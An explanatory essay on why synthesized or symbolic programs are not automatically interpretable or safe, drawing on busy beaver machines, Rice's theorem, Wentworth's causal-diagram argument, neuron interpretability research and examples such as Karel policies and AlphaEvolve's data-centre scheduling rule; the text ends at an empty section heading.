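# Why symbolic or synthesized programs are not automatically interpretable or safe

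## What it means to understand a program

A symbolic system is a computer system made of explicit symbols and rules, such as lines of program code, formulas of logic or a diagram of causes and effects. A neural network's behaviour comes instead from millions or billions of numerical weights set by training, which mean almost nothing to a person who looks at them one at a time. Researchers worried by this opacity have developed methods that learn from data, as neural networks do, but produce a program. The appeal is that people can read a program, and so should be able to find out what it does and whether to trust it.

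Papers often assume that programs are interpretable. In *Towards Explainable Decision Making with Neural Program Synthesis and Library Learning*, Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023) constructed small programs that imitate a maze-navigating neural network in order to explain its behaviour. They chose programs because these are "inherently interpretable and can be verified for correctness". In *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, a survey of ways to combine neural networks with program search, Chaudhuri writes that interpreting such a model consists of "reading its code step by step" and knowing what the basic operations of the language mean.

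Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a description of what it should do. In the classical version, the description is a specification, a precise statement of the requirement, such as "given any list of numbers, return the same numbers in increasing order". In inductive program synthesis, the user can instead supply just a few examples, say that "Ada Lovelace" should become "Lovelace, A.", and the synthesizer looks for a program that reproduces them. The user can also supply only a way to score programs, and the synthesizer looks for one that scores well.

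Designers often keep the search manageable by confining it to a domain-specific language, a small programming language whose building blocks suit one kind of task. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses one for Karel, a simulated robot in a grid world. The language has five actions (including moving and turning left), five perceptions (such as whether the cell in front is clear), loops and if-statements. The paper's system found programs in this language from the score alone. A program like this, which decides what an agent does in each situation, is called a programmatic policy.

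Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. A proof about a sorting routine can therefore cover every possible list, while a thousand successful tests show only that it sorted those thousand lists. The guarantee still depends on the compiler, runtime, proof checker and hardware, which make up the proof's trusted computing base. If the compiler mistranslates the sorting routine, the program may put a list in the wrong order even though the proof is valid.

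In the best cases, a synthesized program is easy to understand and nearly as accurate as a neural network. Chaudhuri's survey gives the example of a program that decides from tracking data whether two laboratory mice are "sniffing". It consists of one if-statement and three formulas, and has an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a neural network. The survey explains the program in two sentences: if the mice are close together, they are sniffing, and otherwise they are sniffing if their accelerations differ little.

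That explanation is slightly less precise than the code. The if-condition is 0.0217 times the distance minus 0.2785, and when it fails the program computes 1.822 minus 0.2143 times the distance. If a positive value counts as yes, the program outputs no for mice between about 8.5 and 12.8 units apart, whatever their accelerations, because they are too close to reach the acceleration test and too far apart to pass the distance test. Readers can find this gap in a few minutes by working through the formulas, which is an advantage of code, but they will miss it if they read only the English version.

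### Senses of "interpretable"

Zachary Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that many authors call their models interpretable without arguing for it, and he distinguished several things they might mean by the word.

The strictest sense is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton notes that this can depend on the size of the model or on the length of the computation. These can differ, since a decision tree may have many branches while any one prediction passes through only a few. Simulatability is also a matter of degree. Lipton argues that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network, so by this standard a program is not interpretable merely because it consists of rules.

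Decomposability is a weaker requirement, that each part of a model have an intuitive explanation. A node in a medical decision tree, for example, might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton cautions that even these explanations can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system, so a reader who interprets that weight in isolation may get the direction of vaccination's effect wrong.

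One of the maze programs that Eberhardinger and colleagues print shows how different these two demands can be. Each operation is simple, but the program nests seven anonymous functions and numbers its variables so that the same symbol refers to different things at different depths. All the program does is compare the contents of two particular cells in the agent's view, then move the agent forward if they differ or turn it left if they match. Nothing in the code explains why those two cells matter. The experiment also gave reason for caution about using programs to explain other systems. Two of the search methods tried for comparison produced programs that always inspected one fixed cell. The team concluded that these programs did not represent the network's decision process, even where they reproduced its actions.

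Lipton's last kind of transparency concerns the procedure that produced the model. One can prove that training will converge to a unique solution for a linear model, but not for modern deep learning. Synthesized programs can come from transparent or opaque procedures. Some synthesizers enumerate candidates according to the grammar of the language and discard those that provably cannot meet the specification. Others, as Chaudhuri describes, let a large language model propose the code. Both methods can produce similar-looking programs, but the language model's process is opaque even when the program is readable.

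Safety also requires predicting what a system will do on inputs that nobody has tried. An audit tries to make such predictions, to find out whether the system *would* do something its owners do not want. People who trust readable code assume that anyone who can simulate a program, or explain each of its parts, can also predict this behavior.

### Ten rules and 47 million steps

A very small program is enough to test that assumption. A Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that sits on one cell at a time, and a handful of internal states. At each step, the machine looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a table to find what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the table of a machine with five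 states and two symbols, and so ten rules. It starts in state A on a tape full of 0s.

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, go to D |
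| E | halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

A person can read this program in a minute and run it with pencil and paper. The first four steps write four 1s, and the sixth and seventh erase two of them. Each entry is clear, but it is hard to tell from them whether the machine ever stops. It stops when it first reads a 0 in state E, at step 47,176,870. Somebody who carried out one step a second without a break would get there in about eighteen months. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine in 1989, after Marxen left a search program running over a weekend. According to Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation's Limits*, he at first took the result for a bug and spent several hours debugging.

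There is a better way to understand the machine than to step through it. Michael Buro demonstrated in November 1990, more than a year after the discovery, that it is in effect doing arithmetic, and BusyBeaverWiki's *5-state busy beaver winner* sets out the analysis. Every so often the tape holds an unbroken row of *x* 1s, with the head in state A on the blank cell just to the left. What happens next depends on the remainder when *x* is divided by 3:

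- remainder 0: the machine returns to the same arrangement with a row of (5*x* + 18)/3;
- remainder 1: it returns with a row of (5*x* + 22)/3;
- remainder 2: it halts.

Starting from the blank tape, the lengths are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284, and the last leaves remainder 2. Fifteen lines of arithmetic replace 47 million steps. Most programmers would call this understanding the program, and none of it is visible in the table. Even with the new rule, one still has to compute the sequence to learn that it ends at 12,284.

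The machine is known as a busy beaver. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked which machine of a given size runs longest before halting. The best five-state machine at a 1983 contest in Dortmund ran for 134,467 steps. Marxen and Buntrock's machine then held the record for decades, but nobody could prove that no other five-state machine would beat it. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that no one would ever find a proof. An online collaboration called bbchallenge found one in spring 2024.

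There are about 16.7 trillion five-state tables. Blanchard and colleagues cut these down to 181,385,789 by filling in a table entry only when a machine reaches it, and then had to establish whether each remaining machine halts. The long runs were easy to check, since a modern computer can simulate 47 million steps without trouble. It was harder to show that the other machines go on forever, because running a machine can't prove that it never halts. Most of the methods look for a set of situations that includes every situation the machine reaches, contains no halting one, and is closed, meaning that the next step from any situation in the set leads to another in the set. A machine inside such a set can never stop. The general methods failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One falls into a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. Another has at most ten table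 entries, yet the machine-checked proof that it never halts runs to almost 7,000 lines.

Busy beavers are extreme cases that researchers picked from trillions of candidates because they run so long, and they look nothing like code written for colleagues to follow. Most tiny programs are predictable, and general methods settled all but 13 of 181 million machines. The example establishes that a completely legible program can behave in ways that take years to work out, but not how often this happens. However, a synthesizer also uses a score to pick its programs from an enormous number of candidates. Unless the score rewards legibility or the language enforces it, there is little reason to expect the chosen program to resemble code written for others to follow.

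The same episode shows how useful formal verification can be. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev published a program that he claimed settled all but 43 of the five-state machines, in about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal. All the code was available, and readers had to understand it to believe his result, but Justin Blanchard told Quanta Magazine that a reviewer would "just give up". The 2024 proof is several times longer, but readers mostly don't need to understand it to believe the result, because it is checked mechanically by a program called Coq. The main statement and its definitions are in a separate file of 121 lines, which a reader can check without knowing Coq. Readers must still trust Coq itself and one standard axiom, that two functions are equal if they agree at every point.

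With six states the difficulty gets worse, and finding a higher-level rule no longer resolves it. The machine called Antihydra is equivalent to a procedure a schoolchild could carry out: start with 8; replace an even number *x* by 3*x*/2 and an odd one by (3*x* − 1)/2; halt if the count of odd numbers exceeds twice the count of even ones. Whether it halts is an open mathematical problem, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains that nobody can settle the six-state case without solving a problem of this kind. Blanchard and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the chance of its halting at a decimal with more than 224 million zeros after the point, so it almost certainly runs forever. They add, however, that bad probabilistic models can predict certain halting for machines proved to run forever.

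In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) have since used an AI system to find exact arithmetic descriptions of this sort for eleven more six-state machines. Machine-checked proofs confirm that the descriptions are correct. The researchers write that "simple transition rules do not imply predictable behavior", and nobody yet knows whether any of the eleven machines halts.

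### What Rice's theorem rules out

These cases reflect a general result that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. If a property concerns what programs do when they run, rather than how they are written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the property "returns the square of its input". Given any program *P* and any input for it, one could write a new program that first runs *P* on that input, ignores the result, and then returns the square of its own input. The new program computes squares if *P* eventually stops, and computes nothing if *P* runs forever, so the checker's result for the new program would show whether *P* halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer that question for all programs, so the perfect checker cannot exist. The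 same construction works for other properties, such as "never outputs a zero" or agreement with a given specification. The limit also applies to human readers as long as they follow a fixed method.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but leaves open the possibility of proving things about any particular program. In the five-state result, for example, a collection of partial tests and 13 individual proofs settled whether each machine on the list halts, even though no universal test for halting exists. One common way to work within the theorem's limits is to allow a test to return "unknown", as each of those partial tests could. Another is to accept only programs that come with a proof, or to restrict the language so that proofs become easier to find.

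Explicit code helps a good deal with verification. Chaudhuri points out that formal methods work efficiently on programs that are small or that can be split into separately checkable pieces, and that neural networks are not small and cannot be split this way. He also describes policies in which a short symbolic test chooses between a simple formula and a neural network. The verifier treats the network's output as arbitrary and tries to prove the whole program safe for any output, so a successful proof does not require anyone to understand the network.

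Explicit code therefore raises three separate questions: whether people can follow how its parts combine to produce its behaviour (structural interpretability), whether they know what each part stands for in the world (naming interpretability), and whether it does what its owners wanted. Anyone can follow the five-state champion one step at a time, though its state C stands for nothing. The third question can't be settled from the code alone, because a proof shows only that the code meets its specification. Lipton cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A reader could understand that rule perfectly, and it could match the hospital records, but a hospital that used it to decide who could wait would endanger its asthma patients.

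## A causal diagram with its labels removed

The five-state busy beaver's states are named with letters, which nobody expects to mean anything. Most symbolic systems use words instead. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a 2022 LessWrong post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that such systems seem easy to understand mainly because of those words. The post drew replies from people who build the systems he was criticising.

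His example is a small causal diagram of the kind used by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has five nodes, and an arrow from one node to another means the first influences the second. Arrows run from *season* to *sprinkler* and *rain*, because people water more in summer and it rains more in spring. Arrows also run from *sprinkler* and *rain* to *wet*, which describes the sidewalk, and from *wet* to *slippery*.

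Each node comes with a table of probabilities that depends only on the nodes pointing to it. To get the probability of a complete situation, one multiplies the entries (the bar means "given"):

P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet)

If every node has two possible values, this takes 11 numbers, whereas a table of every combination would take 31.

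Suppose that in summer the sprinkler runs on half of all days, it rains on one day in five regardless of the sprinkler, and the sidewalk is wet exactly when the sprinkler has run, it has rained, or both. The sidewalk is wet on 60% of summer days, and it has rained on a third of those, so someone who sees a wet sidewalk should put the chance of rain at one in three. If they then learn that the sprinkler ran, they should lower it to one in five, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. These results agree with common sense, and the model seems easy to understand without explanation.

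Wentworth points out that if the names are replaced with random strings, the same mathematics could equally describe his sleep, with room temperature and exercise in place of the sprinkler and the rain.

| Original name | Random string | A different use of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| season | qf7 | season |
| sprinkler | zk2 | bedroom too hot |
| rain | m9x | no exercise that day |
| wet | b4t | bad night's sleep |
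| slippery | w0p | unproductive next day |

When qf7 and b4t are both 1, the probability of m9x is one in three, and when zk2 is also 1 it is one in five. The computer does the same multiplications as before. A reader can still check the arithmetic, but cannot tell whether the answer is sensible or what observation would show that it is wrong.

Wentworth accepts the objection that causal models were never meant to connect labels to the world, but he says that making this connection is "exactly what interpretability is all about". A typical success in neural network research is finding a neuron (a unit whose output is a single number) that reliably gives a high value when the input contains a tree. Researchers then know what the neuron stands for. Doing the same for a causal diagram would mean ignoring a node's label and working out from its behaviour what it tracks. The word "tree" next to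 a node doesn't help anyone check that the node really tracks trees. Wentworth concludes that interpreting a causal diagram and interpreting a neural network are basically the same problem, and that neural networks at least don't look easier to understand than they are.

### Who chose the parts

Several readers objected that the names in a hand-built diagram do have meaning. If a calendar supplies the season and a sensor on the valve supplies the state of the sprinkler, the labels are correct as long as the calendar and the sensor are.

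Wentworth accepted that the problem is much worse in machine-generated systems, but thought that hand-written software has it too. He regarded many common bugs as cases of a variable drifting away from what it is supposed to represent. For example, a program might have a variable called *logged_in* that stays true after the user's session has expired. Anyone who trusts the name will misread the code that uses it. A programmer who finds the mistake knows what the variable was supposed to mean and can make the code fit, but nobody has such knowledge of a variable that a learning algorithm invented.

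How much this matters depends on how much of a capable system people could write by hand. The counter-argument in the discussion was that nobody can hand-code a system that matches deep learning, so a symbolic competitor would also have to learn most of its structure from data. Its nodes would then have no names, and the calendar and the valve sensor would account for only a few of them.

Another exchange concerned a crude tree detector that looks for green pixels. Its proponent called it unreliable but interpretable, because anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in autumn. A critic replied that it isn't interpretable, because it is wrong to interpret it as a tree detector. They agree about the facts, but the proponent's usage seems more helpful to an auditor. Although the code's name is misleading, a reader can see that it detects green and foresee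 the failure without running it. That is possible only because the reader understands what "green pixel" means. If the detector tested a weighted combination of ten thousand pixels, the code would be just as explicit, but the reader could predict very little from it.

The renamed sprinkler diagram is also partly understandable. It shows that w0p depends on the other nodes only through b4t, so anyone who wants to change w0p and can control b4t can ignore the rest. Wentworth concludes that neural networks are no less interpretable, but this follows only if interpretability consists entirely of knowing what the parts stand for. Much of the disagreement with him was about whether that is true.

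### Five parts or a trillion

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with the point of Wentworth's post but complained about its title. Suppose a problem takes N unlabelled parts to solve with deep learning and M with probabilistic programming, which means writing statistical models as programs. Byrnes thought it plausible that M is much smaller than N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic program is obviously more interpretable and the title is wrong. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, the program may still be more interpretable in some literal sense, but people can't understand either system.

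The ratio is a thousand to one in both cases, but the amount of patience needed to inspect every part differs. At one part a second, a person would need five seconds for 5 parts, under an hour and a half for 5,000, and about 32,000 years for a trillion. Byrnes suggested the more defensible title that logic and probability systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

A researcher in probabilistic programming replied that knowing what the parts stand for (naming interpretability) is separate from following how they combine (structural interpretability). The researcher conceded that synthesized programs often have uninformative variable names, but said that most are structurally interpretable in practice because people design the space of programs that the synthesizer searches.

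The researcher gave the example of a system that writes programs to describe data collected over time, such as monthly passenger numbers. It builds each program from components for a linear trend, a repeating cycle, an abrupt change and other patterns. To find out whether the data are likely to be periodic, one can check whether the programs that fit them contain the cycle component. That component's meaning is known because a person put it in the language before the search began. Another example was a model that generates each handwritten character with a small program. Where the synthesizer names variables badly, the researcher expected language models to supply better names, as they had begun to do for deliberately obscured code.

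Another participant in the discussion made a related argument for structure. If researchers found that a neural network was carrying out a known method of probabilistic inference on an enormous diagram, that would be a great advance even if they couldn't read the diagram, because they would know what kind of calculation to expect. People who build the diagram directly know this from the start.

Byrnes was willing to believe all this about handwritten characters. He worried about scaling up to a model of the whole world, which would have to cover the usual colour of tyres, when it is gauche to wear white, and which inequality to try on a given type of mathematics problem. Such a model might be a billion times more complicated, and he expected it to lose its structural interpretability along the way. He also doubted that automatic naming would still work, since it isn't clear what English label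 would fit the intuitions that the physicist Edward Witten uses when he thinks about mathematics. Byrnes accepted that symbolic models are easier to interpret than neural networks, but concluded that the probabilistic approach was in "huge trouble" and deep learning was in even worse trouble.

The researcher replied with examples of existing large symbolic models: the Unity game engine, which simulates a physical world; RenderMan, Pixar's program for calculating how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates how epidemics spread across the globe. Perhaps no single person understands all of any one of them, yet the researcher judged them far more interpretable and useful than neural models trained from data. Byrnes granted that interpretable models can be useful, but he denied that a model simple enough to interpret could be sufficient for artificial general intelligence, meaning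 AI that can do most of what people can.

These examples show that a symbolic model can be too large for any one person to understand and still be workable, which one might doubt given Byrnes's trillion parts. But people wrote the game engine and the simulator, and divided them into parts they could explain to each other. The researcher acknowledged that program synthesis was only beginning to reproduce this ability. The character and time-series programs, which a machine inferred from data, are tiny. So neither side had an example of what they disagreed about, a very large symbolic model learned by a machine.

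### An exact translation that explains nothing

In all the researcher's examples, the structure was readable because of the parts people chose. Symbolic notation alone doesn't make a structure readable, as one can show by translating a neural network into a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests in which each result determines the next test, until a "leaf" gives the output. People commonly cite such trees as examples of interpretable models.

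Consider a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, and one layer of three hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and then applies the function R, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. This function is called ReLU, for "rectified linear unit", and it is a standard ingredient of neural networks. The network's output is

R(*x*) + R(*y*) − 2R(*x* + *y* − 1).

Once we know which of the three units are above zero, all the Rs disappear and a linear formula remains, so the tree only has to test the units one after another.

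| Is *x* > 0? | Is *y* > 0? | Is *x* + *y* > 1? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2 − *x* − *y* |
| yes | yes | no | *x* + *y* |
| yes | no | yes | 2 − *x* − 2*y* |
| yes | no | no | *x* |
| no | yes | yes | 2 − 2*x* − *y* |
| no | yes | no | *y* |
| no | no | no | 0 |

The tree agrees with the network on every possible input. It has seven leaves instead of eight, because two numbers that are both zero or less can't add up to more than 1.

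The same method works for any network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Geometrically, each unit divides the space of inputs in two with a flat boundary (a straight line when there are two inputs), and the boundaries together cut the space into regions. Each region has its own linear formula and needs its own leaf. With *n* units and *d* inputs, the number of regions is at most

C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*),

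where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. For three units and two inputs this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, so the example reaches the maximum. For 100 units and 10 inputs, it is about 1.9 × 10¹³, or 19 trillion.

A network of that size is tiny by modern standards and is fully described by 1,201 numbers, but the equivalent tree could have 19 trillion leaves. The tree's tests are no easier to understand than the units they came from, since each compares a weighted sum of ten inputs with a threshold. A person can still trace any single prediction through at most 100 tests, and Lipton allowed that a big tree may be easy to follow in this sense. But doing the same calculation in the original network would take about as much effort.

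A program-synthesis researcher who commented on Wentworth's post thought that being able to trace a decision back through a tree "counts as victory" over neural networks. Another commenter doubted that this would help much with a tree that imitated a large language model. Any decision could be traced afterwards, but it would still be very hard to predict what the tree would do in new circumstances without running it, and an auditor needs such predictions. The researcher had in mind trees that only approximate a trained model. These can be much shorter than an exact translation, but only because they omit some of what the model does, which may include the rare behaviour an auditor is looking for.

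### Short programs extracted from small networks

The three-unit network has a simple description that neither its formula nor the seven-row table makes obvious. If *x* and *y* are always 0 or 1, the output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Programmers call this "exclusive or". To get from the table to that description, a reader has to know which inputs actually occur and then notice a pattern in the outputs.

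In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of discovery. Their method, MIPS, trains a neural network to do a task and then extracts a short Python program from it. The networks are recurrent, meaning they read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory as a list of numbers.

Take a network that has to report whether it has seen an odd number of 1s so far. MIPS would proceed roughly as follows:

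1. It searches through many network designs for the simplest one that does the task perfectly, and trims away redundancy in the trained network.
2. It looks at the values that the memory takes. They could in principle be anything, but for a task like this they should gather into two tight clusters, one for "odd so far" and one for "even so far". MIPS gives each cluster a whole-number label, here 1 and 0.
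3. It records which cluster follows which, and so obtains a lookup table with four rows. Label 0 followed by input 1 leads to label 1, label 1 followed by input 1 leads to label 0, and an input of 0 changes nothing.
4. It searches for a short formula that reproduces the table. In this case the formula is exclusive or, applied to the old label and the new input, and it fits in one line of Python.

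MIPS solved 32 of the 62 algorithmic tasks it was tested on. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, solved 30 when asked to write code from a description in words. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not, GPT-4 solved 11 that MIPS did not, and neither solved 19. Language models have improved greatly since then, so these results don't indicate how MIPS would compare with a current one. But MIPS used no human-written code as training data, and its 32 successes show that training can produce an algorithm that a machine can then recover and write in readable form.

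MIPS succeeds where the tree fails because it finds a regularity and discards everything else. This depends on the memory falling into neat clusters. Michaud and colleagues worked with small recurrent networks on well-defined tasks. Scaling up to large transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, remains a major challenge because their internal states don't cluster so neatly. The labels in MIPS's programs are also easier to interpret because the task is known. Anybody who knows that the task is to track odd and even can see what the labels 0 and 1 stand for. If the task were to predict the next word of any text on the internet, a reader would have much less idea which algorithms to expect.

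Even without names, a reader can sometimes recognise a whole piece of an algorithm. One of Wentworth's commenters gave the example of a section of a system that carries out a Fourier transform, a standard way of splitting a signal into frequencies. An engineer could replace that section with a call to a trusted library without learning what the signal represents.

### Neurons with names

When Wentworth compared a node to a neuron, he remarked that single neurons were probably the wrong thing to look at, which was the common view. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. In a project that Nick Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, researchers could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by their most generous measure.

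In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this picture was mostly mistaken. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two poles. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

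Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers had cited it for years as an arbitrary mixture, but he now thinks it detects V-shaped contours. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its response. A bad label ("cats and cars") seems to have made people think the neuron had no coherent meaning, whereas the good labels in the sprinkler diagram made people overestimate how well they understood a system.

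The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and measures. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. He cautions that all such figures depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what is regarded as a single thing. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose.

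One way to answer this argument is to test whether the labels predict anything. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a second AI model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since random text will usually have nothing to do with the description. A harder test was to write new text that would activate the neuron. Some of this text activated its neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team still found some neurons with several unrelated meanings.

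*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), part of a research programme at Anthropic, examines both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John, so someone relying on it would have missed what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by the same researchers, reports that neurons also help an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training has put into a model.

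Researchers are now working out what neurons track without help from labels, as Wentworth said one would have to do for the parts of a causal diagram. This narrows the gap in naming between neural networks and symbolic systems. A learned symbolic model whose variables nobody had tested in this way could easily be less well understood than a neural network whose neurons had been tested.

It is also hard to follow how the parts combine. Nanda worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, because a neuron that detects pointed objects might play a quite different role when it is active together with another neuron. The number of combinations is also very large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons a model has to keep for each token if its predictions are to stay almost as good. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the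 share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one neuron a second, just reading the names of the neurons the largest model needs for a single token would take more than three days, and working out how they interact would take longer.

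## Short game-playing and scheduling programs that people can read

A program that steers a robot around a small grid, or decides which job a machine should do next, can be short enough to read in full. Explicit code is most likely to make a system understandable in cases like these. A person chose and named the basic operations, so readers know what they stand for, and the program uses few enough of them that readers can follow how they combine.

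Searching directly through program text is difficult, because changing one word can change a program's behaviour completely. The system that Trivedi and colleagues built for the Karel robot therefore works in two stages:

1. The system generates 50,000 random Karel programs without reference to any task. It uses 35,000 of them to train a neural network that turns a program into a list of numbers and back again, in such a way that programs which behave alike tend to get similar lists.
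2. For a particular task, the system picks a batch of lists, converts each into a program, runs the programs and scores them. It picks the next batch from the neighbourhood of the best ones, and continues until the scores settle or it runs out of attempts.

The neural network only helps with the search. The result is an ordinary program that runs without it.

In one task, the robot has to leave a marker in each of the four corners of the grid. The search produced a program that turns the robot around, moves it one cell, turns it right more than twenty times in a row, puts down a marker and turns it around again. Four right turns make a full circle, so nearly all of these turns have no effect, but the score did not penalise them. Even with the extra turns, a reader can see that the program scores only 0.25 out of 1 because it never takes the robot to the other corners.

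A volunteer fixed this program with three edits. Most of the spinning is still there, but the program now ends like this, in slightly plainer notation:

```
repeat 4 times:
    repeat 9 times:
        move
    put down a marker
    turn right
```

At this point the robot is in a corner, facing along a wall. The second and third lines move it nine cells, which on this grid takes it to the next corner. The fourth line leaves a marker there, and the fifth turns the robot to face along the next wall. The first line repeats this for the four sides, so every corner gets a marker and the program scores 1.

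A reader can also predict when the new version will fail and see how to fix it without running any experiments. The number 9 is right only if the floor is ten cells across, so on a larger grid the robot would put its markers in the wrong places. Replacing "repeat 9 times" with "while the cell in front is clear" would solve the problem.

### Three volunteers and five edits

Trivedi and colleagues asked three people to improve synthesized programs for three Karel tasks. The volunteers could program but did not know the Karel language or the tasks. They had half an hour per program, including time to learn the language. They first changed up to five statements, then tried again with a limit of three. Adding, removing or altering one statement counted as one change.

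| Task | Score of synthesized program | Mean score, up to 3 edits | Mean score, up to 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a marker wherever there already is one | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Leave a marker in each corner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Pick up a marker from every cell | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The average improvement was 97.1% with three edits and 125% with five. Most of this comes from the corner task, where the starting score was so low that any success produces a huge percentage gain. Without that task, the averages are about 46% and 53%. These are still large gains for so few edits, and it is hard to imagine anyone matching them by choosing five weights in a neural network and adjusting them by hand.

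The experiment is weaker evidence that people understood the programs by reading them. The editing screen showed an animation of the current program and a new score after each change, so the volunteers could also make progress by trial and error. The volunteers made the three-edit attempts after practising on the same programs. They also knew what each program was supposed to do, whereas an auditor may be looking for behaviour that nobody has described.

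A separate test better supports the idea that the code reveals what will happen in new situations. Trivedi and colleagues took programs synthesized on small grids and ran them on grids of 100 by 100 cells. The stair-climbing and maze-solving programs kept their perfect scores, while a neural network with the same perceptions fell from 1.00 to 0.04 on the maze. The marker-collecting program dropped from 0.45 to zero. Readers can see why in the code. The stair program loops until the robot finds the marker at the goal, however far away it is. The marker-collecting program is a fixed list of actions with no loops, so it can't visit more cells than the list has moves.

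### A seven-line rule in Google's data centres

Readable synthesized programs also have commercial uses. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of the same name in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google used it to improve how Borg, its data-centre scheduling software, chooses a machine for each computing job.

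A machine can run out of memory while it still has processors to spare, or the other way round, and whatever is left over is then useless. AlphaEvolve's rule tries to avoid this. It takes up seven lines of Python, one of them blank. Let *c* be the processing power that a job needs divided by what the machine has free, and let *m* be the same ratio for memory. The machine's score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

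and the machine with the highest score has priority. Take a job that needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |
| C | 20 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

Machine B comes last because the job would use half of its processors but only an eighth of its memory, which makes stranded memory more likely. The last two terms in the formula produce this effect, since their sum is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room, so C ranks above A.

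The code calls these ratios *cpu_residual* and *mem_residual*. A residual is normally what remains, but here it is the share the job would take up. If the names were accurate, the same formula would favour machines that the job nearly fills, which is the opposite of what it does. Anyone who relies on the names will misunderstand the rule, but the mistake is easy to catch because the definitions are only a line or two above the formula. A reader can also see that the rule would divide by zero if a job asked for no memory, and can check whether such jobs exist.

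By May 2025 the rule had been in use for more than a year, and Google DeepMind reports that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google chose it over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make the same decisions by rewarding good ones. The rule performed better, and Google also valued code because it is easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

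These advantages depend partly on how little the rule has to do. Borg first works out which machines can run a job, and the rule only ranks them. A bad ranking could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without room for it. People also can't learn from the code that the rule saves 0.7%, because the saving depends on the jobs that Google's users submit. Google had to estimate it with a simulator and then measure it across its data centres.

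### Why stop at four levels?

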